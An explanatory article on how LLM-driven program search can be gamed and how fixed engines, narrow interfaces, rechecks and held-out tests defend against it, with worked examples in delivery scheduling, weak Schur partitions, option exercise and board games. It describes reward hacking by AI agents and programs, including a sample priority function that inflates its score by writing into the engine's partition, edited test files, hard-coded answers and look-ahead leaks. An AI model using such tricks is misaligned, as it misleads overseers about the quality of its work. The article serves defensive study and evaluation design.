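# How fixed engines and narrow interfaces keep LLM-written programs from gaming their evaluation

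## How automated program search works and where shortcuts enter

In automated program search, a large language model looks for better algorithms by writing many programs. A computer runs and scores each one, and the best become starting points for the next. Researchers have used the method on open problems in mathematics and on practical code such as job schedulers and load balancers. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made it well known, and OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the method on ten problems from computer systems research, with each run capped at 100 rounds. Most of the problems took a few hours and a few tens of dollars at most. Other runs test thousands of programs.

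At that pace nobody reads every program, and the search keeps or discards each one based on its score. Sometimes a program scores well through an *invalid shortcut*, a way to get a high score without solving the problem the designers intended. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model, or the search process around it, finds and uses such shortcuts. One defence is to let the model write only a small piece of decision-making code and to keep everything else in fixed code that it cannot change.

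### The loop

A *candidate program* is a piece of code that the model has written and submitted for scoring in one round of the search. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the usual loop, and Cheng and colleagues break it into nearly the same parts:

1. The system picks one or more earlier programs, the *parents*, from a database, mostly ones with high scores.
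2. It builds a prompt out of the parents' source code, a description of the problem and a request for an improvement. Scores and error messages from earlier rounds often go in too.
3. The language model returns new code, either as a set of changes to the parent or as a whole new file.
4. Fixed code runs the candidate on a set of test problems. For schedulers and similar software this usually means a simulator, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system.
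5. The *evaluator*, also fixed code, turns the finished result into a score. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the output is a single number for the search to maximise, plus sub-scores and error logs for later prompts.
6. The database stores the program with its score, and the loop starts again.

Many systems run several populations, called islands, side by side and occasionally copy the best programs from one to another. This keeps the search from settling too early on a single idea.

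### The parts, on a small example

In an invented example, a van has sixty parcels to deliver each day, and the goal of the search is a good rule for choosing which to deliver next.

```python
def next_parcel(position, clock, waiting):
    # the model may rewrite this body
    return min(waiting, key=lambda p: distance(position, p.address))

# everything below is fixed
while waiting:
    p = next_parcel(position, clock, list(waiting))
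    if p not in waiting:
        reject()
    clock += travel_time(position, p.address)
    position = p.address
    waiting.remove(p)
    log.append((p, clock))
```

The function at the top is the *policy*, the part of a program that makes choices. The loop under it is the *engine*, which runs the policy, applies the rules and builds the result, here a log of deliveries. An evaluator (not shown) reads the log and computes a score from the minutes driven and the number of late parcels over fifty test days. The engine, the evaluator, the test days and the code that connects them make up the *scaffold*.

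The *interface* is the set of functions that a candidate must supply, with the inputs they receive and the outputs they may return. Here it is one function with three inputs and one output. The *editable region* is the part of the source code that the model may change, here the body of that function. The line that begins `if p not in waiting` is a *legality check*, a test that the engine runs before a proposed move takes effect. It enforces an *output contract*, a stated property that every returned value must have. In this case, the value must be a parcel still in the van.

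These restrictions reduce *search freedom*, the range of different programs the model can write. For example, if the van arrives at 11:50 and the customer comes home at noon, no policy can make the van wait, because the interface has no way to express waiting.

A program with a narrow output can still be sophisticated. Cheng and colleagues studied, among other problems, how to run a job with a deadline on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable at any time. The policy returns one of three answers: use a cheap machine, use a reliable expensive one, or pause. The search found a policy that tracks how long cheap machines have tended to last and, near the deadline, doesn't return to them until they look stable. It saved 6% more on average than the best published policy and met every deadline.

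Operating system designers made the same separation fifty years ago. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974), in *HYDRA*, described the kernel (the privileged core) of an operating system for a machine with up to sixteen processors. They listed the separation of mechanism and policy among its principles, crediting Per Brinch Hansen with the arguments for it. Mechanisms such as protected access to hardware might belong in the kernel, but policy decisions "certainly are not" appropriate there. Their stated reason was flexibility, since the separation leaves hard decisions to whoever builds the higher-level system. The designers also distrusted user-level programs. Their later book, *HYDRA Cmmp An Experimental Computer System* (1981), assumes that any such program has bugs and may be malevolent, so the kernel validates each operation on a device before carrying it out. For scheduling, an outside policy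 program sets priorities and time slices, and the kernel does the rapid switching itself, because calling the policy program at every decision would be too slow. Levin, Cohen and colleagues (1975), in *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA*, discussed the separation at length and reported that the only policy left in the kernel arbitrates between conflicting requests, and only as far as fairness demands. The idea is still in use. *PageFlex*, for example, moves decisions about memory paging out of the Linux kernel. A Hydra policy could harm other users but was not scored, while program search adds a score that a program can inflate.

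### How one inflated score spreads

Suppose now that the model writes the whole route planner, which returns a list of parcels in delivery order. In one round, its planner groups parcels by postcode and, through an ordinary bug, leaves out those without one. The evaluator adds up driving time and counts late parcels. A parcel that never leaves the depot adds no driving time and is never counted as late, so the score improves.

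The program loses parcels by accident, but it now ranks first, so it becomes a parent. Its children mostly keep the grouping code because most changes are local. A later candidate that loses a few more parcels will score even higher.

Selection can strongly favor a program with an inflated score. Ishibashi and colleagues drew the parent from the top 20% of programs by score with probability 0.7, and otherwise from the remaining 80%. Their islands held at most five programs each, so the top 20% of a full island is one program. If the draw happens within the island, a program whose inflated score ranks it first is the parent in about seven rounds out of ten, and has less than a 3% chance of being passed over three rounds in a row. Copying between islands spreads it further. In the same study's OpenEvolve runs, each prompt also included the three best-scoring programs, so the model can be shown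 a shortcut even when another program is the parent.

Shortcuts did less damage than one might expect in a search for ways to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which caps the sum at √(26/π), about 2.88, and the best human result is 2.634. With no check for hacks, the highest recorded score from the stronger of two models was above ten billion. After Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, the best packing from the unchecked runs still scored 2.63599, level with the best of the checked runs, although they argue that one such hack can make the rest of a search effectively meaningless. This comparison rests on only two runs per setting, and while a score of ten billion is easy to spot afterwards, the same filter would have missed a shortcut that scored 2.70.

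Selection on a flawed score is enough to produce shortcuts, even without a language model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their makers. Many of these solutions exploited loopholes in a reward or a constraint. The paper is a sequel to a 2020 collection about evolutionary algorithms, which have no concept of cheating.

### Four kinds of shortcut

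The lost parcels are a case of **an invalid result that the evaluator accepts**. The output breaks a rule of the problem that no code checks. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) traces its failures to an unenforced property of this kind. A result can also have the right form but be worthless. In early experiments for *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a project that trains models to do machine-learning engineering, some of the smaller models shuffled the sample file that shows the answer format and submitted it. The shuffled file earned a little reward on hard tasks, and training stalled at that point.

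A program may also use **forbidden information**. A delivery planner that could open the file of test days could read in advance which customers would cancel. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models improve the software around an AI agent, a model with web access could look up the benchmark's answers instead of working from the permitted evidence. *FrogNano* (2026), which covers the training of a small coding agent, lists among its warning signs hidden test content that the agent obtains from a later version of the project's code or over the network.

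Another shortcut is **reading or altering the grader or its memory**. The short engine above allows this even though the model may edit only one function. The engine gives the policy a copy of the list, but in Python the copy points to the same parcel records. If a policy overwrote every address with the van's current position, each trip would take no time. The van would deliver sixty parcels in the minute it left the depot, and the legality check would pass every delivery. With coding agents, the more familiar form is editing the test files. *FrogNano* tracks patches that delete or relax a check in a graded test and marks them as ineffective, presumably because the grader uses its own copy of the file.

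The last kind is **exploiting noise or known test cases**, which can happen even when every output is legal. When a search keeps the candidate with the best noisy score, it selects partly for luck. In the simplest case, K candidates are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The winner looks better than it is by σ × κ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives κ as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If the error in measured driving times has a standard deviation of 3 minutes, choosing among sixteen equally good planners therefore produces an apparent gain of about 5 minutes.

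Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where models rewrote their own prompts. Like program search, these loops keep whichever version scores better. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the version they would replace, so chance could easily determine which one was kept. When the loop reused the same 16 test items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on fresh items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

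A cruder shortcut is to hard-code the answers to known test cases. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes some agents that do this after opening the test-case file, and others that hard-code the answer to a worked example in the problem statement without opening any file.

Real cases often fit more than one of these categories, and researchers define reward hacking differently. The study of escalation channels counts editing the test files as reward hacking, even if the submitted answer is correct, but does not count reading them. *FrogNano* counts obtaining hidden test content, whether or not the agent uses it, so the hacking rates from the two studies measure different things.

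### Four points of defence

Each kind of shortcut has a place in the design where it is cheapest to stop, though the match is loose.

| Point of defence | Setting for the delivery scheduler | Shortcut it mainly closes |
|---|---|---|
| What the program may return | The number of one parcel still in the van | Invalid results |
| What it may see | The van's position, the clock, today's waiting parcels | Forbidden information |
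| What it may edit | One function body, and none of the engine's records | Reading or altering the grader |
| What trusted code recomputes | Driving times from the engine's own address table; scores on new days | Noise and known test cases |

Restricting what a program may return can make a class of errors impossible. A policy that picks one parcel at a time cannot leave any out, because the engine keeps calling it until the van is empty. If the program has to return a complete route, the route can still serve as a *certificate*, an output that separate trusted code can check without trusting the program that produced it. A few lines of code can confirm that each parcel appears exactly once and recalculate the driving time.

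Limiting what a program may see is harder when the task requires that information. *Evo-Bench* could not simply block web access, because some of its tasks are search tasks.

The editable region can range from one function to nearly everything. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) froze only the minimal interface that its evaluator required and opened the rest of an agent's software to change, including prompts and tools. *Evo-Bench* gives the model its own working area and keeps scorers, test definitions and the round count in fixed code outside it. The overwritten addresses show that limiting changes to source code is not enough; the running program must also be unable to write to the engine's memory. The delivery engine could give the program read-only copies, accept only a parcel number in return, and look up the address in its own table.

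These three limits don't stop a program from scoring well through luck or memorisation. The policy could use a table to recognise each of the fifty test days from its first few addresses and replay a precomputed route, and every move would be legal. A *held-out test*, an evaluation on data that played no part in the search, exposes this. When scores vary from run to run, Cheng and colleagues recommend taking the median of several evaluations of each candidate. Hu and Tang found that rescoring the starting and current versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain, but with so few items, any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

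## A rule that only ranks choices: the weak Schur problem

In the narrowest designs, the model's code only scores each option. Fixed code then tries the options in order of score and skips any that would break a rule. The design comes from FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A recent application to the weak Schur problem, a puzzle about sums, is small enough to follow by hand.

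### FunSearch and its skeleton

One of FunSearch's first targets was the cap set problem. It starts from all strings of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. The task is to collect as many strings as possible so that no three of them add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The model writes one function, `priority`, which takes a string and returns a number. A fixed program, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues call a skeleton, serves as the engine. In the supplement to their paper, it works as follows:

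1. Call `priority` on every string and store the results.
2. Add the string with the highest number to the set.
3. Strike out every string that would complete a forbidden triple with two strings already in the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no strings remain.

The score is the size of the set. The search began with a function that returns 0 for every string. In eight dimensions, it found a function that builds a set of 512 strings, larger than any known at the time, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

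The stated reason for the skeleton was to improve results, not to prevent cheating. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accepted that a fixed skeleton may rule out some programs, because it lets the model focus on the part that is hardest to write and makes it less likely that a mistake in routine code will ruin a program.

They tested this on a related problem, finding a type of building block for large cap sets. With the skeleton, two of five runs found a block of the full size. In a comparison version, the model's code had to return the whole ordered list of options instead of a number for each, and none of the five runs succeeded. Fixed code still checked every addition in that version, so the skeleton helped by making good programs easier to find, not by keeping out invalid sets.

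Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this a "hard-soft" setting in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which presents their rebuilt version of FunSearch for working mathematicians. The model's function can be imprecise because rigorous code uses it to produce the result. They expect FunSearch to be most useful on problems of this type.

### The weak Schur problem

The weak Schur problem is to sort the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, as far as possible, into a fixed number of classes so that no class contains two different numbers and their sum. A class that meets this condition is called *weakly sum-free*. The numbers 1 and 2 may share a class, because 1 + 1 = 2 uses the same number twice.

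The weak Schur number WS(n) is the largest N for which the numbers from 1 to N fit into n classes. The known values are 2, 8, 23 and 66, for one to four classes. For five classes, Eliahou and colleagues published a partition of the numbers up to 196 in 2012. G. W. Walker had claimed sixty years earlier, without proof, that 196 was the exact value, and a commenter in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, wrote in 2013 that he was probably right. The general upper bound, n! × n × e rounded down, is 1,630 for five classes.

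The problem suits FunSearch well because a short program can check any proposed partition, and the partition's length gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026) let the model write a single function, `priority(i, k, partition)`, which returns a number for how strongly to favor class i for the number k, given the classes built so far.

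The engine, `solve(n)`, starts with n empty classes and takes the numbers in increasing order. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def fits(group, k):                    # the legality check
    return not any(a != b and a + b == k
                   for a in group for b in group)

def solve(n):                          # the engine
    partition = [[] for _ in range(n)]
    k = 1
    while True:
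        ranked = sorted(range(n),
                        key=lambda i: -priority(i, k, partition))
        home = next((i for i in ranked if fits(partition[i], k)), None)
        if home is None:
            return partition           # no class can take k
        partition[home].append(k)
        k += 1
```

For each k, the engine ranks the classes by priority, with ties going to the lower index. It then places k in the highest-ranked class that passes the check. If no class passes, it stops. The evaluator counts the entries in the finished classes. The model writes no part of the loop or the check.

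### Two rules, traced by hand

With two classes, A and B, the simplest rule always scores A higher. Another rule does the same except for the integer 7, where it scores B higher.

| Number | Always A first | A first, but B for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | B, because 1 + 2 rules out A | B |
| 4 | A | A |
| 5 | B, because 1 + 4 rules out A | B |
| 6 | B, because 2 + 4 rules out A | B |
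| 7 | A | B |
| 8 | None: 1 + 7 rules out A, 3 + 5 rules out B | A |
| 9 | | None: 1 + 8 rules out A, 3 + 6 rules out B |

The always-A rule produces {1, 2, 4, 7} and {3, 5, 6}, and scores 7. Putting 7 in B instead produces {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, which scores 8, the known maximum. According to the OEIS, no other two-class partition reaches 8.

Both rules rank A first for 3, 5 and 6, even though A is illegal for those numbers. The engine tries A, finds the forbidden sum and moves on to B. A rule's preference therefore does harm only when the preferred choice is legal but unwise, as with putting 7 in A.

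A bad rule might put 1 and 4 in A, and 2 and 3 in B. The engine then stops at 5, because 1 + 4 rules out A and 2 + 3 rules out B. This gives a score of 4, the lowest possible. The engine stops at a number only if each class contains a pair with that sum, and 3 and 4 have only one such pair each. So every two-class rule that runs properly scores between 4 and 8 and produces a valid partition.

### Why the ranking cannot make a partition invalid

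The same guarantee holds for any number of classes. Whatever `priority` returns, once the engine has placed the numbers from 1 to k, each is in exactly one class and every class is weakly sum-free.

The proof is by induction on k. The classes start empty, so they are valid. Suppose the classes for 1 to k − 1 are valid, and the engine puts k into a class S. The other classes don't change, so any new forbidden sum must be in S and involve k. The number k can't be one of the summands, because the sum would exceed k, which is the largest number in S. So k would have to be the sum of two different members of S, and the engine checked that it wasn't before placing it. If no class passes the check, the engine returns the classes for 1 to k − 1, which are valid by assumption.

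This argument doesn't depend on the ranking, which only sets the order in which the engine tries the classes. Even a rule that returned random numbers would produce a valid partition. A rule that crashes or runs forever produces no partition, so FunSearch runs each candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time and memory limits, and discards programs that fail.

The proof holds only if the check is correct and lies outside the candidate program. The class lists must also contain exactly what the engine put there, because the check compares k only with the numbers in those lists.

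### What happens if the rule can write to the partition

That last condition needs care, because `priority` receives the partition as an input and could change it, like the delivery policy that overwrote addresses. With the simplified engine above, the following rule would exploit this:

```python
def priority(i, k, partition):
    if k == 8 and i == 0:
        partition[0].extend([1] * 1000)
    return 1 if i == 0 else 0
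```

This is the always-A rule with one addition. When the engine calls the function to get priorities for 8, the function also adds a thousand extra copies of 1 to class A. Neither class can take 8, so the engine stops as before. But an evaluator that only counts entries now counts 1,007, even though the partition covers only seven numbers.

Anyone who knows that two classes can hold at most 8 numbers would notice this trick, but it is harder to spot with five classes. A rule that reached 195 without cheating could add twelve copies and score 207, still far below the theoretical limit of 1,630. A rule could also remove numbers from a class just before the check and put them back later, so that the check compares k with an incomplete list.

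This analysis uses a simplified engine. Vicenzi and colleagues report no such incident. They describe their final rule as read-only, and their published pseudocode leaves out the engine's internal guards, which may well prevent these edits.

The engine can protect the partition by passing it to the rule as a tuple of tuples (Python's unchangeable lists). Copying only the outer list isn't enough, because the copy still contains the engine's own class lists. FunSearch's cap set engine avoids the problem by passing each string as a tuple and collecting every priority before it starts to build the set, so the rule never receives a partial result. The weak Schur rule does use the partial result, and its final version considers each class's size, how far it extends and which sums it already contains.

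The other protection is a final recheck of the finished classes. Separate code confirms that each number from 1 to N appears exactly once, then tests every pair. For N = 195, there are 97² = 9,409 pairs of different numbers whose sum is at most 195, which is trivial for a computer to check. Vicenzi and colleagues ran this test on their final partition and found no violation. Rechecking the winning result is enough to support a published claim, but protecting the search requires rechecking every candidate, because a program with a false score could otherwise become a parent.

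The appendix of *AgentDiscover* (2026), a study of automated discovery with little fixed search machinery, reports a similar failure that really occurred. In one task, programs reorder the rows of a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The evaluator did not check that the returned table contained the original rows. One candidate discarded the input, returned the same long row repeatedly, and scored 0.994, while the best valid reordering scored 0.737. For tasks in which a candidate could interfere with the scoring itself, the researchers now run its code separately, accept only the proposed solution in the expected data types, and compute the score in a process where the candidate's code has never run.

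### 195 numbers with FunSearch, 207 with a SAT solver

The rules from the search matched the known maxima of 8, 23 and 66 for two, three and four classes. For five classes, the best rule reached 195, up from a baseline of 124 and one short of the partition from 2012.

In the 195 partition, the second class begins with 3, the third with 9, the fourth with 24 and the fifth with 67. Each of these is one more than a known maximum (2, 8, 23 and 66), so the rule opens a new class only when the earlier ones can hold no more. The fifth class then takes every number from 69 to 135.

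An older 195-number partition, given in an OEIS comment, has exactly the same fifth class. The model may have learned this pattern from its training data, or the search may have found it independently. This is hard to settle now because the records of the winning run don't fully specify the model, random seed or search settings. Ellenberg and colleagues raise the same concern about cap sets, since newer models may have been trained on FunSearch's record-breaking program.

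All five classes are closed to 196 because each already contains two numbers that add up to it: 1 + 195, 3 + 193, 9 + 187, 24 + 172 and 67 + 129. Placing 196 would require moving an earlier number to another class, which the greedy engine cannot do. The always-A rule got stuck at 8 for the same reason, since moving 7 from A to B would have made room for 8.

Vicenzi and colleagues therefore tried a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each variable stands for a statement such as "12 is in class 4". The conditions require that every number has exactly one class and that no two different numbers share a class with their sum. Unlike the greedy engine, the solver can undo any choice. For the numbers up to 207, the problem had 1,035 variables and 56,334 conditions, and the solver found a solution in about 107 seconds. A separate check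 of all 10,609 relevant pairs confirmed the solution. Five classes can therefore hold at least 207 numbers, so Walker's value of 196 was wrong.

The solver did, however, have hints from Fred Rowley, who had already found a partition of the numbers up to 207 and shared a note about its structure. Vicenzi and colleagues took from the note the classes of fourteen small numbers and a pattern that repeats every four numbers between 100 and 120. These hints do not weaken the proof, because they only narrow down the partitions that the solver considers. The solver's partition also differs from Rowley's on 16 of the 207 numbers, even when the class names are matched as well as possible.

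The hints make the comparison with FunSearch uneven. They place 4 in the third class and 12 in the fourth, much earlier than the 195 partition opens those classes. A rule that fills the early classes as far as possible would never start this way, and FunSearch was given no hint to do so. Vicenzi and colleagues report neither a SAT run without the hints nor a FunSearch run with them. The gap of twelve therefore combines the benefits of being able to revise choices and of having information about the answer.

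The narrow interface also allows a rule that reaches 207. Given any valid partition of the numbers up to 207, a rule can return 1 for the class that contains k and 0 for the others. The greedy engine would then rebuild the partition number by number, and every placement would pass the check. This differs from the delivery example, in which no policy could make the van wait. Here a suitable rule exists, but the search has to find one that makes the right early choices, because they can't be corrected later. FunSearch is also unlikely to produce a table of 207 class labels, since it picks shorter programs more often when scores are equal.

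Vicenzi and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to this greedy engine and this particular rule, not to a general limit of FunSearch. Experiments by Ellenberg and colleagues support this, because changing only the engine had large effects. They looked for large sets of points on a square grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. On a 32 × 32 grid, an engine that adds points in order of priority reached 46 points, and the maximum is 56. Building mirror symmetry into the engine raised the result to 52. Another engine starts with a full grid and removes points until no isosceles triangle remains. One rule evolved for it left only 8 points on a grid of the same size, and on average the learned rules did worse than random removal.

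In another variant, the model's function took the points chosen so far and returned the next point itself, instead of a number for each point. The function had more freedom, but it could now repeat a point or return one outside the grid, so the engine had to limit the number of suggestions. The results were still worse than with the simple ranking.

SAT solvers don't always do better. The supplement to the FunSearch paper compares FunSearch with a leading solver on five sizes of the cap set building blocks. For each size, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours each. Without added hints, the solver succeeded only on the smallest size, while FunSearch succeeded on four. With hand-made restrictions, the solver succeeded on three. FunSearch succeeded on all five after the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of its programs and built it into the engine.

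If the model isn't allowed to write the whole algorithm, the natural next step is to improve the engine. Vicenzi and colleagues suggest using a learned rule to guide an exact solver that can revise its choices. The model's code could still be limited to ranking options, while the solver enforced the condition on sums.

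## Limiting what a program can see and do: option exercise and board games

A weak Schur rule may look at everything, because the problem has no hidden information. But an investor doesn't know next month's price, and a card player doesn't know the opponent's hand. For problems like these, the interface has to restrict the program's inputs as well as its outputs.

### Exercising an option without seeing the future

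A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price K, the strike. Exercising it when the market price is S earns K − S, or nothing if S is above K. A *Bermudan* option can be exercised on any one of several set dates. On each date the holder must decide whether to take the payoff or wait, so a policy is a short program that takes the current price and the date and returns "exercise" or "continue".

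Suppose a put option has a strike of 100 and the price is 90. The holder can exercise today and earn 10, or wait a month, when the price will be 80 or 100 with equal probability. Waiting pays 20 or 0, which is also 10 on average (ignoring interest), so no rule that relies only on prices known so far can average more than 10. But a program that could read next month's price would wait when the price was about to fall and exercise today when it was about to rise. It would earn 20 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 15, which is 50% more than the best legitimate rule earns. The program would be useless in a real market because it couldn't read future prices there.

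People in finance call this look-ahead bias, and it usually happens by accident. For example, a program might rescale each price by the average over the whole period, which includes prices from later dates. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) precisely defines a program as free of this bias if it makes the same decision in any two runs that agree on everything available by the time of that decision, even if the runs differ afterwards.

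Testing for leaks is unreliable. Fonseca planted 33 leaks in a set of data pipelines. A detector that compares pairs of runs missed 18 of them, and one that splits the data into different time windows missed all 33. A static checker, which analyses a pipeline without running it, missed none, but it also rejects some clean pipelines. It requires that the time when each piece of data becomes available not depend on the data's values. Fonseca proves that without this condition, no checker can correctly decide every case.

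It is simpler to keep the future out of the program's reach, as Qian (2026), in *Auditing LLM Program Search for Bermudan Stopping with Primal–Dual Certificates*, did. Each candidate is a complete Python program with two functions. `fit` receives simulated price paths for training, and `predict` makes the decisions. A simplified version of the evaluator's loop looks like this, where `candidate` is a connection to a separate, sandboxed process:

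```python
candidate.fit(training_paths)
for path in pricing_paths:               # new paths, never sent whole
    for m, price in enumerate(path):
        last_date = (m == len(path) - 1)
        if last_date or candidate.predict(price, m, contract) == "exercise":
            total += discount(m) * payoff(price)
            break
```

The evaluator generates the prices and calls `predict` one date at a time, passing the current price, the date and the contract's public terms. It computes the payoff itself, allows at most one exercise per path and settles the option on the last date. It never imports the candidate's code, so the two share no Python objects and the trick of writing to the engine's lists doesn't work here.

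Fonseca notes that a language model can leak future prices, since it may remember from its training data what a real market did next. Simulated prices also remove this risk, because the model can't remember a path that the simulator has only just drawn. A program could still recompute the rest of a path if it guessed the seed of the simulator's pseudo-random generator. Qian reports no such attempt, and an unpredictable seed would prevent it.

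### A bound on the distance from the best rule

Let L be the average discounted payoff that a rule earns, and let V\* be the highest average that any rule without foresight can earn, so L ≤ V\* by definition. For most contracts nobody knows V\*, so you can't tell from a rule's score alone how much it could improve.

Option theory supplies an upper bound, U. The idea is to give an imaginary holder full knowledge of the future, but to charge for it. Let Z(m) be the discounted payoff from exercising on date m. Let M(m) be the running winnings from a side bet that starts at zero and is fair at every step, so that its expected change is zero given everything known so far. (Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.) A rule without foresight can't profit from a fair bet by choosing when to stop. If the rule stops on date τ, then E[M(τ)] = 0, and therefore

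E[Z(τ)] = E[Z(τ) − M(τ)] ≤ E[max over m of (Z(m) − M(m))] = U.

The inequality holds because the expression on the right picks the best date on each path with hindsight. Since this is true of every rule without foresight, it is true of the best one, so V\* ≤ U. Subtracting L from L ≤ V\* ≤ U gives

0 ≤ V\* − L ≤ U − L.

In the example with the price of 90, a side bet that never pays gives U = 15, the value of full foresight. A better bet wins 10 if the price falls and loses 10 if it rises. After subtracting the winnings, waiting is worth 20 − 10 = 10 if the price falls and 0 + 10 = 10 if it rises, and exercising today is also worth 10. So U = 10, which equals V\*. Any fair bet gives a valid bound, but the bound is tight only if the bet cancels the advantage of foresight. Qian built the bet from a standard pricing method's estimates of the option's value, using extra simulations at each date.

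A rule can fall short of the best one by at most the gap U − L. If L is 9 and U is 10, the rule loses at most 1, whatever its code looks like. This holds only if the rule cannot see future prices. A program that earned 15 by reading them would break the first inequality. If U were 10, its gap would be −5, which is obviously wrong, but if U were 15, its gap would be 0 and it would look perfect.

The inequalities also apply to the true averages, but the evaluator can only estimate L and U from a finite number of simulated paths. It therefore reports an estimate of the gap rather than a proof. Some solvers, by contrast, return certificates that separate code can check exactly.

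### A better score from a worse rule

Qian's searches started from Ridge least-squares Monte Carlo, a well-established method that uses regression to estimate the value of waiting and exercises the option when the immediate payoff is higher. "Ridge" refers to a penalty that keeps the regression coefficients small. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 24 attempts to improve on this method. In half of them, a planning step first chose what to change, and in the rest the model wrote the program directly. Five attempts timed out.

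No selected program beat Ridge consistently or by more than sampling error. On held-out contracts, Ridge earned 0.1511 times the strike on average, and the best generated programs from the two setups earned 0.1499 and 0.1501. The standard error for a single put was about 0.003, so these small differences could be due to chance.

Qian also ran twelve attempts to compare two ways of giving the planner its search history. Here, a composite score chose the winners. For each contract, the evaluator took the estimated gap as a share of the strike and added a margin for sampling error, 1.96 times the sum of the standard errors of U and L. The score was the average over contracts plus a quarter of the 90th percentile, and lower was better. Only one program improved on Ridge:

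| Part of the score | Ridge | Selected program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap, U − L | 0.111128 | 0.111309 | +0.000181 |
| Margin for sampling error | 0.043353 | 0.042835 | −0.000518 |
| Quarter of the 90th percentile | 0.046665 | 0.046700 | +0.000035 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 0.201146 | 0.200843 | −0.000303 |

The gap grew, meaning the program earned slightly less than Ridge. It still won because its payoffs varied less, which reduced the margin. On held-out contracts, however, it scored worse than Ridge, 0.0758 against 0.0746 (lower is better).

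In the example above, exercising today always pays 10, while waiting pays 20 or 0. Over 1,024 simulated paths, the margin for waiting is 1.96 × 10/√1024, or about 0.6, and the margin for exercising today is zero. A score of this type would rank exercising today above waiting even if exercising today paid only 9.5.

The program saw only what the interface was supposed to show it, and nothing suggests that the model was optimizing for the margin. But the score rewarded something other than payoff, which a sealed interface can't correct. Qian advises against using this score for selection. A better method is to run both rules on the same simulated paths and compare their payoffs directly. U is the same for both, so it cancels out. The original 24 attempts used this kind of comparison as feedback, and it didn't support an improvement for any of the six leading programs.

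Ordinary luck causes similar trouble in searches with no such margin. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over ways of combining small language models to write code. Each generation used 25 problems, so one lucky answer added 4 percentage points to a score. When the researchers averaged five runs instead of using one, scores in the main configurations fell by 5 to 7%.

Qian also fixed the selected programs before looking at the held-out results. For one of the three random seeds, a program that the search had not selected beat Ridge on held-out contracts, 0.07447 against 0.07465. Someone choosing a program after seeing those results could have reported that as a success.

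### A loose bound and little room to improve

Six of the held-out contracts were puts on a single asset. For these, a binomial tree, which works backwards through a fine grid of possible prices, gives V\* to about five decimal places. Qian could therefore split Ridge's estimated gap into two parts. The gap averaged 0.0973 times the strike, of which 0.0011 was the rule's own loss and 0.0962, or about 99% of the total, was the distance between U and V\*.

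A loose bound does no harm when comparing two programs, since both have the same U, but it makes it impossible to certify that a program is close to optimal. The gap scores of all the generated programs and nearly all the regression-based references lay within 0.0015 of each other, far less than 0.0962.

The bound would also be a poor detector of leaks. V\* averages about 0.151 on the six puts, so a program with access to future prices could earn around 64% more than the best rule without that access before its average gap turned negative. The limits on what the program sees therefore have to prevent leaks.

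The right to exercise early also added little value, averaging only 0.0018 times the strike across the six puts and less than 0.0004 on four of them. For those four, the interest rate was lower than the dividend yield, which leaves little reason to exercise a put early. The 95% upper confidence bound on Ridge's loss was 0.0032, larger than the average value of early exercise, so the test could not distinguish Ridge from the best rule, or either of them from a rule that always waits until the last date.

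The failure to beat Ridge is therefore weak evidence of how well the model can search. A positive control would have helped, in which the search starts from a deliberately weak rule to see whether it can repair it. Qian suggests this but didn't run one. A simple hand-written threshold policy in the same study would have been a suitable starting rule, since it earned only 0.059 times the strike, well under half of what Ridge earned. The remaining held-out contracts involved several assets and had no reference value, so there may have been more room to improve on those.

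### OptiArena: choosing from a list of legal moves

In *OptiArena*, Peng and Wang (2026) gave twelve language models five chances each to improve a program that plays a game. The games were Breakthrough (a race to get a piece to the far side of the board), Othello, Hex, Connect 4 and the single-player puzzle 2048. The main runs were split into two sets, each with 60 combinations of model and game. The models started from a deliberately weak player in one set and a competent one in the other.

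The policy is a function that receives the current position, a list of legal moves, the player's number and a time limit. It must return one move from the list. The fixed code does everything else, which includes applying the rules, generating the list, enforcing the time limit and recording the result. Candidate policies run in a container with one processor core, 2 GB of memory and no network. They may not open files, start other programs or import the benchmark's own code.

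The model receives its programs' results, including short records of some games, but never the hidden opponents' source code or the final test positions. After the fifth edit, a fixed rule selects one program, which then plays 50 games from new starting positions.

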